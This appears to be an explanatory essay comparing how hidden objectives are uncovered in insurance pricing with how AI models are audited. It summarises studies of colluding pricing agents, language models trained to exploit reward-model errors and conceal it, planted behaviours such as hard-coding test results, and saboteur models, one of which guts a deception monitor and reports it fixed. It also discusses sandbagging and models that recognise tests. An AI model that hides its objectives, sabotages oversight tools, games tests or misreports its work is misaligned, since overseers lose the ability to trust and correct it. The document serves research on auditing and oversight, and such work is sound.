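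A decision tree can't prove that the retention models caused the split, because a crude rule based on current premiums could have produced the same pattern. The analysis also did not measure a loyalty penalty, because the customer data included how long people had been with their previous insurer but not how long they had been with Allstate.

Two California cases concern loyalty more directly. Customers sued Farmers Insurance in 2015, alleging that it used price optimisation to overcharge people who had stayed a long time. Farmers replied that nobody could sue it over rates the state had approved. If that argument is right, a regulator who approves a filing without understanding it may protect the insurer from lawsuits. The two sides settled in 2019. In the other case, The Markup's *Newly Public Documents Allege Allstate Overcharged Loyal California Customers $1 Billion* (2022) reports that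 documents filed in an administrative proceeding alleged that Allstate had overcharged loyal customers by that amount. The parties agreed to try mediation in January 2022.

### Who finds hidden objectives in pricing?

The table puts these cases beside the Australian and lending cases described earlier.

| Case | Who brought it to light | What people inside the firms had done |
|---|---|---|
| British price walking | The regulator, with consultant actuaries, and a consumer charity | Some firms had measured the gap by tenure |
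| Direct Line's renewal prices | Not public | Set aside half of the refunds in the 2022 accounts |
| IAG's cupping rule | Consultants | Staff had raised concerns years earlier |
| Allstate's Maryland plan | The state regulator, then journalists | Designed the plan and defended it |
| Upstart's approval gap | An advocacy group, then an outside monitor | Reported that internal tests found no unlawful discrimination |
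| US credit card scoring models | Federal examiners | Had not searched adequately for alternatives |
| US mortgage rates | Academic researchers | Not public |

Regulators appear so often in these cases mainly because they can demand data. They can also compare firms, which an insurer's own staff cannot easily do. Consultants have a similar advantage, which helped Deloitte recognise the problem with IAG's discounts.

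Much of the outside researchers' careful work depended on data that others had obtained. The reporters reviewed hundreds of Allstate's filings from across the country, but only Maryland's contained prices for individual customers, because regulators there had insisted on them. Allstate's plans in at least ten other states mentioned retention models in 2020, but outsiders could not tell whether those models worked the same way. The Citizens Advice estimate also relied partly on official figures.

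Other staff sometimes noticed a problem before anyone outside did, although those at IAG who worried about cupping did not manage to stop it.

None of the discoveries in the table is credited to an in-house validation team. The clearest example of an in-house discovery comes from the FCA, which reported in 2019 that a few British firms had changed or dropped rating factors linked to vulnerability. The regulator did not name the firms or say which of their teams did the work, so it may have been validators, pricing analysts or compliance staff.

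Not every case should count as a failure of validation. Allstate already knew that its retention models predicted retention, and British pricing teams knew that they were raising margins at renewal. Outsiders revealed these practices to the public, but inside the firms nobody with the authority to object was inclined to do so. Direct Line's miscalculation, however, was an ordinary error of the kind that validators are supposed to find.

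### The catches that nobody publishes

The table also leaves out problems that firms fixed before launch. If a validator persuades an insurer to drop a biased input, there is no scandal to make the input public. The insurer has no duty to announce the change and has some reason to keep it quiet.

This omission can hide almost any level of validator performance. Two industries might each have 100 pricing systems with a hidden objective. In the first, validators catch 90 before launch, and regulators later find five of the ten that got through. In the second, validators catch none, and regulators find five of the 100. The public sees five scandals that validators missed in each industry, even though the validators' success rate is 90% in the first and zero in the second.

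Discoveries made after launch also get uneven publicity. Regulators publish their findings to justify new rules, and charities and journalists publish theirs to attract attention. Consultants' discoveries mostly become public when a court case exposes a company's emails. An employee who finds a fault in a live system is more likely to go unnamed in a statement that "the company" has identified an error.

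The known cases can still show that serious problems get through validation, how long they last and what kinds of check would have caught them. Calculating a success rate would require the firms' private records. A regulator could ask every insurer to list the pricing changes that validators forced before launch, which would at least reveal successes that were never made public.

Such a list would still omit the faults that nobody found. An insurer could address this by planting faults deliberately. It might hide a different unstated aim, such as an extra 3% at every renewal, in each of 20 copies of its pricing system, then give the copies to validators who do not know what to look for. If they found 12 of the 20, their success rate would be 60%, with a plausible range of roughly 36% to 81%. This estimate would apply only to faults similar to those the insurer had thought to plant.

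## How do auditors look for an objective that a system has learned?

In most of the pricing cases so far, a person chose what the system would maximise, so a reviewer with enough access could read the objective in the code. But a system that learns by trial and error can learn an objective that isn't written in any code or document. Researchers have studied this in simulated markets, where pricing agents learn to keep prices high, and in language models, where researchers plant an objective and test whether auditors can find it.

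### Pricing agents that learn to keep prices high

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues simulated a market with two sellers of similar products, using a separate agent to set each seller's price. The agents knew nothing about demand and could not communicate, and the researchers gave them no goal except profit.

Each agent used Q-learning, a simple method that stores what it has learned in a table. A row stands for a situation, which here means the two prices that the sellers charged last time. A column stands for a price the agent could charge now. With 15 possible prices there are 225 rows and 3,375 cells, and each cell holds an estimate of the total profit that would follow from choosing that price in that situation. After every period the agent updates one cell:

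new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit now + δ × best value in the next row)

In the main experiment, the learning rate α was 0.15 and the weight on the future δ was 0.95. Suppose a cell holds 5.0, the agent earns 0.3, and the best cell in the next row holds 5.2. The cell then rises to about 5.04. The agent usually picks the price with the highest value in the current row, but sometimes tries a random one, less often over time.

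The formula contains no term for keeping prices high. Yet once the agents' behavior had stabilized, typically after hundreds of thousands of periods, they nearly always charged more than competing sellers would. In this market, competition would lead to a price of about 1.47, and a monopolist owning both products would charge about 1.93. On a profit scale from 0% (competition) to 100% (monopoly), the agents scored 85% in the main experiment and 70% to 90% across a wide range of settings. The score was 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

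High prices alone did not show what the agents had learned, because the agents might have failed to discover that undercutting was profitable. So the researchers forced one of the trained agents to cut its price for a single period, then let it go back to setting prices from its own table. When both had been charging 1.78, the rival cut its own price to about 1.54 in response. Prices then climbed back, in most cases within five to seven periods.

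Under the study's demand formula, an agent that cuts its price from 1.78 to 1.62 earns about 10% more in that period. If the rival then charges 1.54 and the first agent charges 1.58, the first agent earns about 23% less than it did before the cut. Across all the runs, the rival's reaction made the cut unprofitable more than 95% of the time.

Calvano and colleagues concluded that the agents had learned to collude, which to economists means that each seller keeps its price high because the other would punish it for undercutting. Two further experiments support this conclusion. In one, the researchers made the agents care much less about future profit, so they had little reason to fear punishment. The score fell to 16%, not far above what rounding to the 15 allowed prices could produce. In the other, the agents could not remember past prices, so they could not punish undercutting, and the score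 was also low.

### Was it punishment?

A punishment should follow a price cut but not a price rise, because a rise helps the other seller. In *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, Epivent and Lambin (2024) found that price rises also set off price wars.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of agents. The rival cut its price in 1,013 pairs after a forced cut, and in 960 after a forced rise. In 914 pairs, every possible combination of starting prices led back to the same prices. Prices in those pairs would have recovered after any disturbance, so the recovery is weak evidence of how the agents respond to cheating. Calvano and colleagues had found much the same in 92% of their runs, but took it as a sign that the agents had learned to resume cooperation.

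Lopes de Moraes and De Losso accept that a rule that punishes every departure from the usual price, up or down, could still keep prices high. They therefore tested whether cheating would be profitable. Cutting the price for one period lost money in 92% of pairs, which matches the original finding. But they calculated that the best possible response to each rival's fixed table raised profit by an average of 17.5%. This suggests that prices stay high because the agents never found the profitable way to cheat. The agents' coordination also depended on their partner. When the researchers paired agents from different runs, with learning switched off, a price score from 0 (competition) to 1 (monopoly) fell from 0.67 to 0.13.

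Some evidence supports the original study. After a small forced price cut, both agents cut their prices further before raising them again, which is hard to explain as a passive drift back to normal prices. In about half of the runs in the main experiment, neither agent could have done better against the other's strategy. The critics found that at least one agent could have done better in all but one of their pairs. Training may explain part of the difference, because the critics stopped after two million steps and restarted the market every 10,000 steps. They trained only five pairs in the original way.

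The critics are right that the forced price cut cannot by itself show that the agents were punishing each other, since a forced price increase gives nearly the same result. Customers pay too much under either explanation. Six years later, the researchers still disagree about what the agents had learned, even though they could read every number in the agents' tables and rerun the market as often as they liked.

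### Pricing agents built on language models

Few firms would let an agent experiment on customers for hundreds of thousands of periods. A language model doesn't need this training because a firm can describe the task to it. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024, last revised August 2026), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer put agents based on OpenAI's GPT-4 into a similar two-seller market for 300 periods. They told the agents to seek the highest long-run profit, but did not mention collusion or reveal that the rival was also a computer program.

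The researchers ran the market 21 times with each of two prompts. One repeated that the agent should focus on profit, and the other pointed out that charging less than a competitor usually means selling more. A shopkeeper could write either prompt in good faith. Both produced prices above the competitive level, but the first led to higher prices and to profits close to a monopolist's. When the researchers asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it answered no, so asking the model about its intentions would not have helped.

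Each agent did leave written plans for its next turn. Of 88,419 sentences in these plans, 239 mentioned price wars, nearly all about avoiding one. To test whether such sentences affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the market to an early period, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it choose a price again. Over 3,024 trials, this raised prices by an average of about 5% of a monopolist's markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by a similar amount. The researchers also erased the agent's other notes each time. This could have affected prices too, but it would not explain why the two kinds of sentence had opposite effects.

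They also found that an agent tended to charge less after its rival did, which fits a punishment strategy. But ordinary competition produces the same pattern, which weakens the evidence. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, calculate that a seller who cares only about today's profit would match 29% to 44% of a rival's price cut.

Tran and Yu improved the forced price cut test by adding a comparison. They copy a running market, force one agent in the copy to cut its price, and let both versions continue with the same random numbers. Suppose both sellers charge 1.81 and the forced agent drops to 1.63. If its rival then charges 1.63 in the copy but 1.81 in the original, the rival has matched the whole cut, which counts as a response of 1. To count as punishment, the response must be larger than a competitive one, and the cut must not be profitable. They also confirmed that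 the test could detect agents they had told to punish.

| Agent | Response to a forced price cut | Does undercutting pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 1.30 | No |
| GPT-5.2, set up as in Fish and colleagues | 1.01 | Unclear |
| gpt-oss-20b, set up the same way | 0.23 | Unclear |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.09 | Yes |
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained against a rival that copies its last price | 0.00 | Yes |
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained against a rival that undercuts | 1.00 | No |

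The last two rows are the most useful for auditors. When each of these agents played against a copy of itself, it earned about 96% of the extra profit available to a monopolist. An auditor could not have distinguished the two agents by their prices or profits. But the first had only learned not to start a price war and would not have punished a rival for undercutting it, while the second matched price cuts. The second result was also unreliable, since only four of nine training runs produced an agent that punishes price cuts.

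Of nine language models tested in the pricing game without extra training, only GPT-5.2 punished, and only two of its eight sessions looked like a cartel. Most of the agents that wrote about price wars never started one. An agent's written plans can give an auditor useful hypotheses, but the auditor needs to check them against what the agent does.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that the reasoning behind high prices matters less than the prices themselves, because the prices harm customers. In the paper's experiments, two patient agents based on the language model DeepSeek-R1 charged about 22% more than the competitive price. The gap fell to 10% when one agent pursued only immediate profit, and to 7% when one had less data on its rival's past prices. With five sellers, it was 3%. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one reduced it only to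 21%.

That argument is sound for a regulator deciding whether customers are being overcharged, but it is less helpful for choosing a remedy. Hiding rivals' prices might stop agents that keep prices high by punishing each other, but it would change nothing if each agent follows a fixed markup regardless of its rival's prices.

### A language model with a planted objective

Researchers can argue for years about what a pricing agent is trying to achieve because nobody has the right answer to check against. Planting a known objective provides that answer. For example, an insurer could test its validators by hiding an unstated aim in copies of its pricing system. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, published in March 2025 by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes this kind of test on a language model.

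The planted objective exploited a weakness in how developers train chatbots. A second model, called the reward model, scores the chatbot's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model imitates human judgement and makes mistakes, so a chatbot can learn to give answers that score well instead of answers that help the user.

Anthropic's researchers invented 52 such mistakes. One was that reward models give high scores to recipes containing chocolate, even omelette recipes. The researchers generated fake blog posts, academic papers and other documents describing the mistakes, and trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on them. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the 52. The model now readily disclosed that its objective was to get high scores, so they also trained it never to disclose this.

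The other five mistakes tested whether the model had learned a general aim or just 47 separate habits. Adding chocolate to recipes has nothing in common with the other behaviours except that, according to the fake documents, reward models give them all high scores. If the model had learned only separate habits, they would not have led it to exploit the remaining five mistakes. It exploited those too, which is good evidence that it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models.

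### How three of the four teams found it

The same researchers then gave the model to four teams without revealing its objective or how they had trained it. Three of the four teams also received a representative sample of the training data. After the teams had investigated freely, the organisers told each one about one of the 52 behaviours and asked what caused it and what else the model did for the same reason. To answer correctly, a team had to attribute the behaviour to errors in reward models and list the behaviours.

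The three teams with training data succeeded by finding the small set of documents about reward models. They could then read the list or prompt the model for everything it had learned about reward models.

The teams looked for the objective in several ways. By talking to the model, they found oddities such as chocolate in a sushi recipe, but when they asked about it, the model replied only that chocolate adds depth of flavour. When they asked it to rate its own personality, it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. They learned more by writing the start of the model's answer themselves, as a private note about what not to mention. The model sometimes completed the note with a reference to reward models.

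On the fastest team, one researcher found the training documents about reward models in 90 minutes using a sparse autoencoder. This tool breaks the activity inside a model into many "features", each of which tends to be active on a particular subject. The researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours and looked through the features that became active. One of these features was also active on those documents.

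Anthropic later found that an ordinary search of the training data, using the same sentence, worked as well as this method, which had at first seemed to read knowledge that the model was hiding. The sentence and the documents were both about AI systems misbehaving, so any tool that matched texts by meaning would have connected them.

The autoencoder did better on a harder test. Searching the training data for text similar to a chocolate omelette recipe returns other recipes. The features active while the model writes that recipe include some about errors in reward models. By switching those features on and off, the researchers showed that the features caused the model to add the chocolate. This is stronger evidence for the tool, although it comes from a follow-up by people who already knew the model's objective.

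The team without training data had no documents to search, and it failed to find the objective. Anthropic considers data access crucial to the result but warns against drawing strong conclusions from four teams. If one team was going to fail for some other reason, such as less skill at questioning models, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be this one.

### The open replication

Nobody outside Anthropic could examine that model, so Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues built a public version from Llama 3.3 70B, which anyone can download (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, 2025). They used the same fake documents but a simpler training method, which compares high-scoring and low-scoring answers. Their model also learned to exploit mistakes that they had left out of the training.

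The new model was harder to question than the original. In the 2025 study, the researchers got the original model to reveal something about reward models in 1.2% of attempts by having it write the user's side of a conversation, and in 11.4% by having it continue a description of the assistant's strange behaviour. Both methods almost never worked on the new model after the researchers trained it to conceal its objective. An automated questioner also failed, even when the researchers told the questioner what the objective was.

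Looking inside the model was more promising. Among the 20 most active features, the researchers found one that was active when the model added needless decimal places, recommended films or urged people to vote, all of which were planted behaviours. This feature was also active on the fake documents.

But in the original Llama model, that feature activated mainly on technical text, including chemistry. An auditor who did not already know about reward models could easily have ignored it. Sheshadri and colleagues did not ask any teams to audit their model, and they say they do not know whether the feature would have led anyone to the objective.

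### Fifty-six models and an automated auditor

Whether an auditing method works on a model may depend on how developers trained that model. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to find out how much this matters. They planted 14 behaviours in the models, including flattering the user, quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and cheating on programming tests by hard-coding the expected results.

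Each behaviour appears in four models. The researchers planted it either with documents describing the behaviour or with conversations demonstrating it. They then trained the model to conceal the behaviour in one of two ways. The milder method used examples of evasive answers, and the stronger one also penalised confessions.

An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 carried out the audits. It could chat with the model and, in most experiments, use one extra tool. It then made ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and succeeded if any of them was correct. The researchers ran 16 audits of each model with each tool, or 896 audits per tool.

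| What the agent could use besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Many varied passages for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many varied conversations in which the model writes the user's part | 53.2% |
| Many varied openings for the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Records of earlier automated tests | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

In the top three rows, another AI model wrote the varied prompts. When the agent had to write its own, the same three techniques worked no better than chat. Agents that could ask the model to continue a passage did not try it in two-thirds of their audits. These results may be partly due to the agent's limitations, and a more capable agent might use the tools better.

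The way the researchers had trained the model affected the agent's success rate at least as much as the choice of tool. Averaged across the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of audits when the model had learned from documents and received the milder concealment training, but in only 22.2% when the model had learned from demonstrations and received the stronger concealment training. In that hardest group, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points over chat alone, and nine of the 12 tools lowered it.

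Tools that look inside the model raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% in the easiest group, but lowered it by three or four points on models with the stronger concealment training. Anthropic's 2025 audit also used a model that had learned about its objective from documents, so the audit's three successes may be weak evidence about harder cases.

Some tools hurt the audits by producing false leads. The researchers steered models towards honesty by changing their internal activity in a direction associated with honest answers. The steered models often reported faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time investigating these faults. Records of earlier tests had a similar effect. After reading them, the agent asked the model fewer of its own questions, and in half of these audits it tested ideas from the records, such as whether the model was trying to preserve itself.

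The agent also misread good evidence. One model became increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and the agent mistook this for sycophancy even though the test records described it directly. In another case, features about the format of programming competitions pointed to the model that hard-coded test results, but the agent responded with general questions about puzzles and code.

In the best cases, tools helped the agent a lot. With chat alone, it identified one model's bias against AI regulation in only one of 16 audits. With a sparse autoencoder, it succeeded in eight, because the active features led it to ask about AI policy. Two of the tools that supply varied prompts each raised the number to 15.

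These success rates are generous because the agent needs only one correct guess out of ten. Every model in the set also has a planted behaviour, so the experiment cannot measure how often the agent would wrongly flag a harmless model.

### Models trained to sabotage Anthropic

Anthropic uses Claude models to help build later ones, and a model whose goal was to damage that work would have many chances to do so. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the company's usual pre-release checks would detect such a model. The test also included harmless models.

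Researchers trained three saboteurs from a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with knowledge of Anthropic's internal systems, but did not train them to evade an audit. They kept the starting version as one harmless model and trained a second on documents about how Claude should behave. In one test, a saboteur had to repair a program that monitored AI systems for deception but kept crashing. The saboteur emptied the program's lists of warning signs and reported the problem as fixed.

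An automated agent generated about 2,100 test conversations, and a researcher who does the same job in the company's real audits had two hours to review the results. He classified all five models correctly, which random guessing would achieve one time in 32. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for the harmless models.

The automated agent did much worse alone. Its summary and average scores singled out only one of the three saboteurs. It had almost always flagged sabotage in the individual conversations, but it lost this evidence when it combined the results. Suppose 20 conversations out of 2,000 contain sabotage and score 10 for misbehaviour, while all the others score 2. The average is 2.08, which is too close to 2 to stand out. The researcher found the other two saboteurs by reading the highest-scoring conversations himself.

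One of the harmless models also produced a false lead by writing a clearly misleading report while monitoring another AI. The researcher looked for more examples and found no clear sabotage, but he could not rule it out. Both harmless models misbehaved more than the Claude models Anthropic sells, which made the saboteurs harder to pick out. All three saboteurs would have stood out on their average scores if compared with the ordinary Claude Sonnet 4.5.

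The test was easy in other ways. The saboteurs sometimes damaged programming work that had nothing to do with Anthropic, so the auditor had more chances to catch them. Some also wrote that they intended to sabotage the company. Even so, the auditor missed some evidence. When the researchers later gave one saboteur the opening words "The next time I'm deployed," it continued with a plan to insert security flaws.

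Treutlein and colleagues say that a model that performed only slightly below its ability would be much harder to catch, because each failure would look like an ordinary error. An auditor would have to compare its average performance across many tasks, which the company's automated agents do not yet do well. A model that recognised the audit as a test could also behave well until the audit ended.

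### Are planted objectives easier to find?

Planted objectives are probably easier to find than ones a system learns in ordinary training, mainly because of how researchers plant them. Anthropic's 2025 model was trained on documents that explicitly stated its objective, and auditors found the objective by finding those documents. A chatbot that learned to seek high scores from its reward model during ordinary training might have no such documents in its training data.

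Planting also leaves traces in the model. When researchers gave the 2025 model an empty prompt, 2.4% of its outputs contained information about the reward model errors. One of the researchers attributed this to adding the documents after the model's main training, and expected a rate of about zero if they had been part of that training. Sheshadri and colleagues likewise warn that their narrow extra training may change a small, easily readable part of a model, while a behaviour that emerged naturally might be spread more widely.

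Auditors in these experiments also know there is probably something to find, so the four teams in 2025 could keep looking until they had an explanation. In an ordinary audit, finding nothing could mean that the model is harmless or that the auditors stopped too early.

Some objectives that arise by accident may instead be easy to discover by asking, because they may come without any concealment. The 2025 model, its replication and the AuditBench models were deliberately trained to resist questioning. Before that training, the 2025 model's answers openly revealed its objective. An experiment that includes only well-concealed objectives would therefore make auditors look worse than they are.

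The pricing agents are the best example here of behaviour that nobody planted. Researchers had no documents to search and no hidden answer to draw out of the agents, so they had to work out from the agents' reactions whether they were following a strategy at all. An auditor could face the same difficulty with a chatbot that agrees with users more often than it should, which might reflect a general aim of pleasing people or a collection of unrelated habits. If the people who trained the model had planted an objective, the auditor could eventually ask them which it was.

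## Which validation practices carry over to auditing AI systems?

The checks that exposed unstated aims in pricing relied on things the firms already had, such as a written promise, a cost estimate or a component that a reviewer could switch off. AI developers have only some of these, so whether a practice carries over depends on what it requires.

### Purposes and promises

A written statement of a system's purpose is useful to a reviewer only if the system could fail to meet it. For example, an insurer's prices can exceed the British limit on renewal prices.

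AI developers mostly write vaguer statements of purpose. Twelve companies have published safety frameworks, which are their policies for managing catastrophic risks from their most advanced models. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored these against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because it set thresholds using words such as "severe" and gave no measurable definition. The scores cover only the written frameworks, so a careful developer with a vague document would score badly.

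Developers could write testable purposes for narrow behaviours. For example, "The assistant's opinion of a business plan does not depend on whether the user wrote it" is about as precise as the British pricing rule. This purpose would not cover most other kinds of flattery, just as the British rule does not cover several ways of overcharging.

An inventory of promises should transfer more easily, because it mainly requires someone to collect the documents. The Australian insurers' reviews worked because a 15% discount is a definite promise and ASIC could sue over it. These conditions hold only partly for AI developers. Under California's SB 53, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is unclear. Most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for decisions as serious as pausing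 development, and a commitment worded that way is hard to violate. Fines could even encourage vaguer drafting, much as an Australian insurer could resolve a mismatch by rewriting the brochure.

Some of AI developers' promises are already clear enough to check. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, recalls that on 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give outside evaluators employee-level access. Two months later Transluce, a non-profit research lab that had agreed to be one of the evaluators, wrote in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access would not be comparable to an employee's. Anyone tracking pledges would have noticed the discrepancy without knowing how a language model works. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a more thorough approach, in which outsiders with secure access to non-public information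 verify developers' claims about safety and security.

### Comparing answers when nobody knows the right one

Most AI behaviour has no equivalent of the technical price, the cost of insuring a customer, which reviewers can compare with the price charged. A price of £400 looks suspicious if the customer costs £300 to insure, but nobody can calculate the correct answer to "Is my business plan any good?" and compare it with a chatbot's reply.

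However, some of the best pricing tests don't need a technical price either. The British ceiling compares two prices from the same insurer, and both could be far above cost. An auditor can likewise give a chatbot the same business plan twice, once as the user's own work and once as a stranger's. If the chatbot gives the plan 8 out of 10 as the user's work and 6 as the stranger's, the auditor can tell that authorship added two points without knowing what score the plan deserves.

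This has the same blind spot as a pair of insurance quotes. A chatbot might guess from an anxious tone that the user wrote the plan, and flatter them in both versions. Some aims also have no obvious pair of cases to compare. To tell whether a model is quietly doing mediocre work on safety research, the auditor needs to know how good the work could have been. Another developer's model could serve as a benchmark, but if both companies trained their chatbots to earn good ratings from people, the two chatbots may flatter users to the same degree. I therefore expect comparison to carry over well where an answer should not depend on some detail, but badly where the model isn't making enough effort.

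### Reading the objective

An analyst can read a price optimiser's goal in its code, but nobody can read a language model's objective this way because the objective, if there is one, is spread across billions of numbers.

This difference matters less than it appears, because a pricing reviewer also has to work out how a profit formula affects loyal customers when the formula contains no reference to loyalty. The journalists who studied Allstate's Maryland plan found its pricing pattern in a table of premiums.

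Developers can also inspect the training data and the instructions for grading a model's answers, which are the closest thing the model has to an objective function. In finance, validators can get this kind of material because firms hold their own data and regulators can demand it. AI developers also hold their own data, so they could give an in-house team full access now, but most outsiders need permission. In Anthropic's 2025 audit, the only team that failed to find the model's hidden objective was the one without access to the training data.

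A model may learn something other than what its developers wanted to reward. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models secretly work against their developers, describes earlier findings of this kind in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). As reinforcement learning went on, models could increasingly favour what the graders preferred over what users had asked for, or over what OpenAI's leaders said they wanted. A reviewer who studied the grading might have suspected this, but the leaders' statements alone would have given no reason to.

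Rerunning a system with one component removed is harder to apply to AI systems. It works on a renewal optimiser because the demand model is a separate part. A developer can also remove the parts around a language model, such as its standing instructions, search tool or safety filter, but can't remove what the model has inferred about the user, because no separate part contains it. The closest equivalent is switching off the model's internal features, which Anthropic's researchers did to show why their model put chocolate in recipes. This method depends on having found the right features.

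Auditors can run a cruder version of the same test by comparing checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training. Suppose a model misleads users in 1% of test conversations before a stage of training and in 6% after it. The comparison measures the effect of the whole stage, so it can't identify which reward was responsible, but it narrows the search to that stage. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI plans to let METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, test checkpoints from OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

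### Systems that recognise a test

A language model may recognise a test and behave better than usual. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists this "evaluation awareness" among the reasons why testing a finished model is not enough. Pricing validation does not prepare reviewers for this problem, because a price optimiser processes a validator's test record like any other customer's.

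A model might behave well in a test because it suspects it is being tested, so the best response is to examine work that was not a test. OpenAI's staff use its models every day, and Apollo Research will assess, among other claims, whether the models have not tried to subvert their developers during that use. A model that suspected monitoring could behave well there too. But if it behaved well in all monitored work, the monitoring would at least have prevented harm in that work, which a one-off test cannot do.

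Monitoring after release matters more for AI than for pricing, and is harder. A loyalty penalty shows up in an insurer's average margins, but a rare behaviour in an AI system barely changes an average. If a model sabotages one task in 100,000, a team that reads 10,000 random tasks has less than a 10% chance of seeing a case. An automated monitor could check a million tasks, about ten of which would contain sabotage. If it caught all ten but also wrongly flagged one harmless task in 1,000, the ten would be mixed in with about 1,000 false alarms.

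Waiting until release to audit an AI model may also be too late, because the model can do damage during training, whereas a faulty pricing optimiser costs customers nothing until it sets a real price. In August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run after an unreleased model accessed outside systems during internal cybersecurity tests, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* already extended risk assessment to some models that only its staff use, to cover the risk that a model gets around oversight.

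### Repairing harm

Australian insurers that broke discount promises had a definite sum to refund, but AI developers seldom do, because it is hard to show that a chatbot's answer caused a loss. For example, someone whose restaurant failed after a chatbot praised the plan might have opened it without the praise.

Some harms are easier to trace. If a developer learned that its coding assistant had been inserting security flaws, it could use any records it had kept to find the affected code and warn the customers.

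Penalising an AI model for behaviour that an auditor found may teach the model to hide the behaviour instead of removing it. AuditBench trained models to do this on purpose. Correcting a pricing system doesn't carry this risk, because an insurer can remove a cupping rule by deleting it. A sensible precaution for AI developers is to keep some tests out of the correction process, then use them to check whether the correction worked.

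### Who can stop a release?

Independent review works in finance when the reviewer does not need the launch to succeed and can appeal to someone who can stop it. Time pressure can easily undermine such a review, as it did for JPMorgan's reviewers in 2012.

*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) proposed that AI companies divide responsibility for risk as banks do. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, developed the case for the third line, internal audit. Internal auditors would report to the board instead of to executives. Part-time directors otherwise depend on executives for information. The auditors would check whether the company's model tests were reliable and whether it followed its own safety framework, and they could also give whistleblowers a contact. Schuett concluded from public information that the leading developers had neither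 an internal audit function nor a chief risk officer.

AI companies show little sign of having adopted these practices. Seven of the 12 companies in the study by Stelling and colleagues scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic described in detail a position resembling a chief risk officer. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI may change this. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) explain that companies signing the code must make somebody responsible for assuring the board that risk management is adequate, and that internal audit could do this.

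A bank's annual timetable would not suit audits of AI models, because major models come out roughly every 110 days and an annual audit would examine about one release in three. Findings about a model's behaviour go out of date quickly, but findings about who can approve or halt a release last longer, so a developer could reasonably audit its decision-making once a year and its models far more often.

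OpenAI has parts of a second line. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, a group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior management can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. The company began rewriting its safety rules in August 2026. The committee appears to have some power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that it had twice formally requested that models be delayed, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). The Federal Reserve once suggested judging validators by whether they had ever changed anything, and two requested delays are decent evidence by that standard.

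In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI calls that standard "an aspirational north star". By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company had introduced safety cases and required one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before public release.

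A safety case puts the burden of proof on the people who want to proceed. An ordinary validator has to find a fault, but under a safety case, an unexplained pattern in the model's behaviour should be enough to justify a delay. This makes safety cases well suited to auditing for hidden objectives. The weakness is that OpenAI both writes the argument and decides whether it is good enough.

### Evaluators inside the labs

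Outsiders could supply some of the missing independence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), outlines possible legislation that would include risk assessments, testing and auditing, and "embedded evaluators", who work inside a company with employee-like access. Anthropic has voluntarily started hosting such evaluators. Its October post *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun work there and would publish its results. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto the team's conclusions, but it can require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

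A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations for its own pilots.

| Evaluator at OpenAI | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, over four months | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work, over six weeks | No published results on models that only OpenAI uses |
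| METR | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run | One run in the first phase |
| Goodfire | Models' internal activity during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

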